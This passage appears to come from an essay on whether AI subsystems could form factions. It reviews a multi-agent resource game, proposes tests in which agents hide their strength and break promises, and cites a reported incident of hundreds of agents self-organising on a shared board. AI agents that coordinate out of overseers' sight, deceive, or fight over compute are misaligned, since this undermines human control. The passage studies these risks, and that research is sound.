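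Unequal power may be more dangerous than labels. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents shared a resource for twelve rounds under rules that let some take their share earlier or take more. Cooperation was fragile under these conditions, which fits Lawson and Oak's view that inequality breaks up political orders. But the agents could not talk, punish each other or form coalitions, so the experiment leaves out much of what a faction does.

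All these agents played for points or votes. They had no long-term tasks to protect, and none could lock another out of a data centre. Their behaviour suggests how a faction might recruit members, but not whether subsystems would fight over resources they needed for years. A better test would give agents different long-running jobs and a fixed amount of real computing power, and let them hide their strength and break promises.

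Some evidence from outside such games suggests that agents can organise in large numbers. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an incident described by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in which about 700 of some 1,200 separately launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board. They took on roles and tasks that nobody had designed. These agents were cooperating rather than competing as factions, but a faction of AI subsystems would need the same ability to organise.
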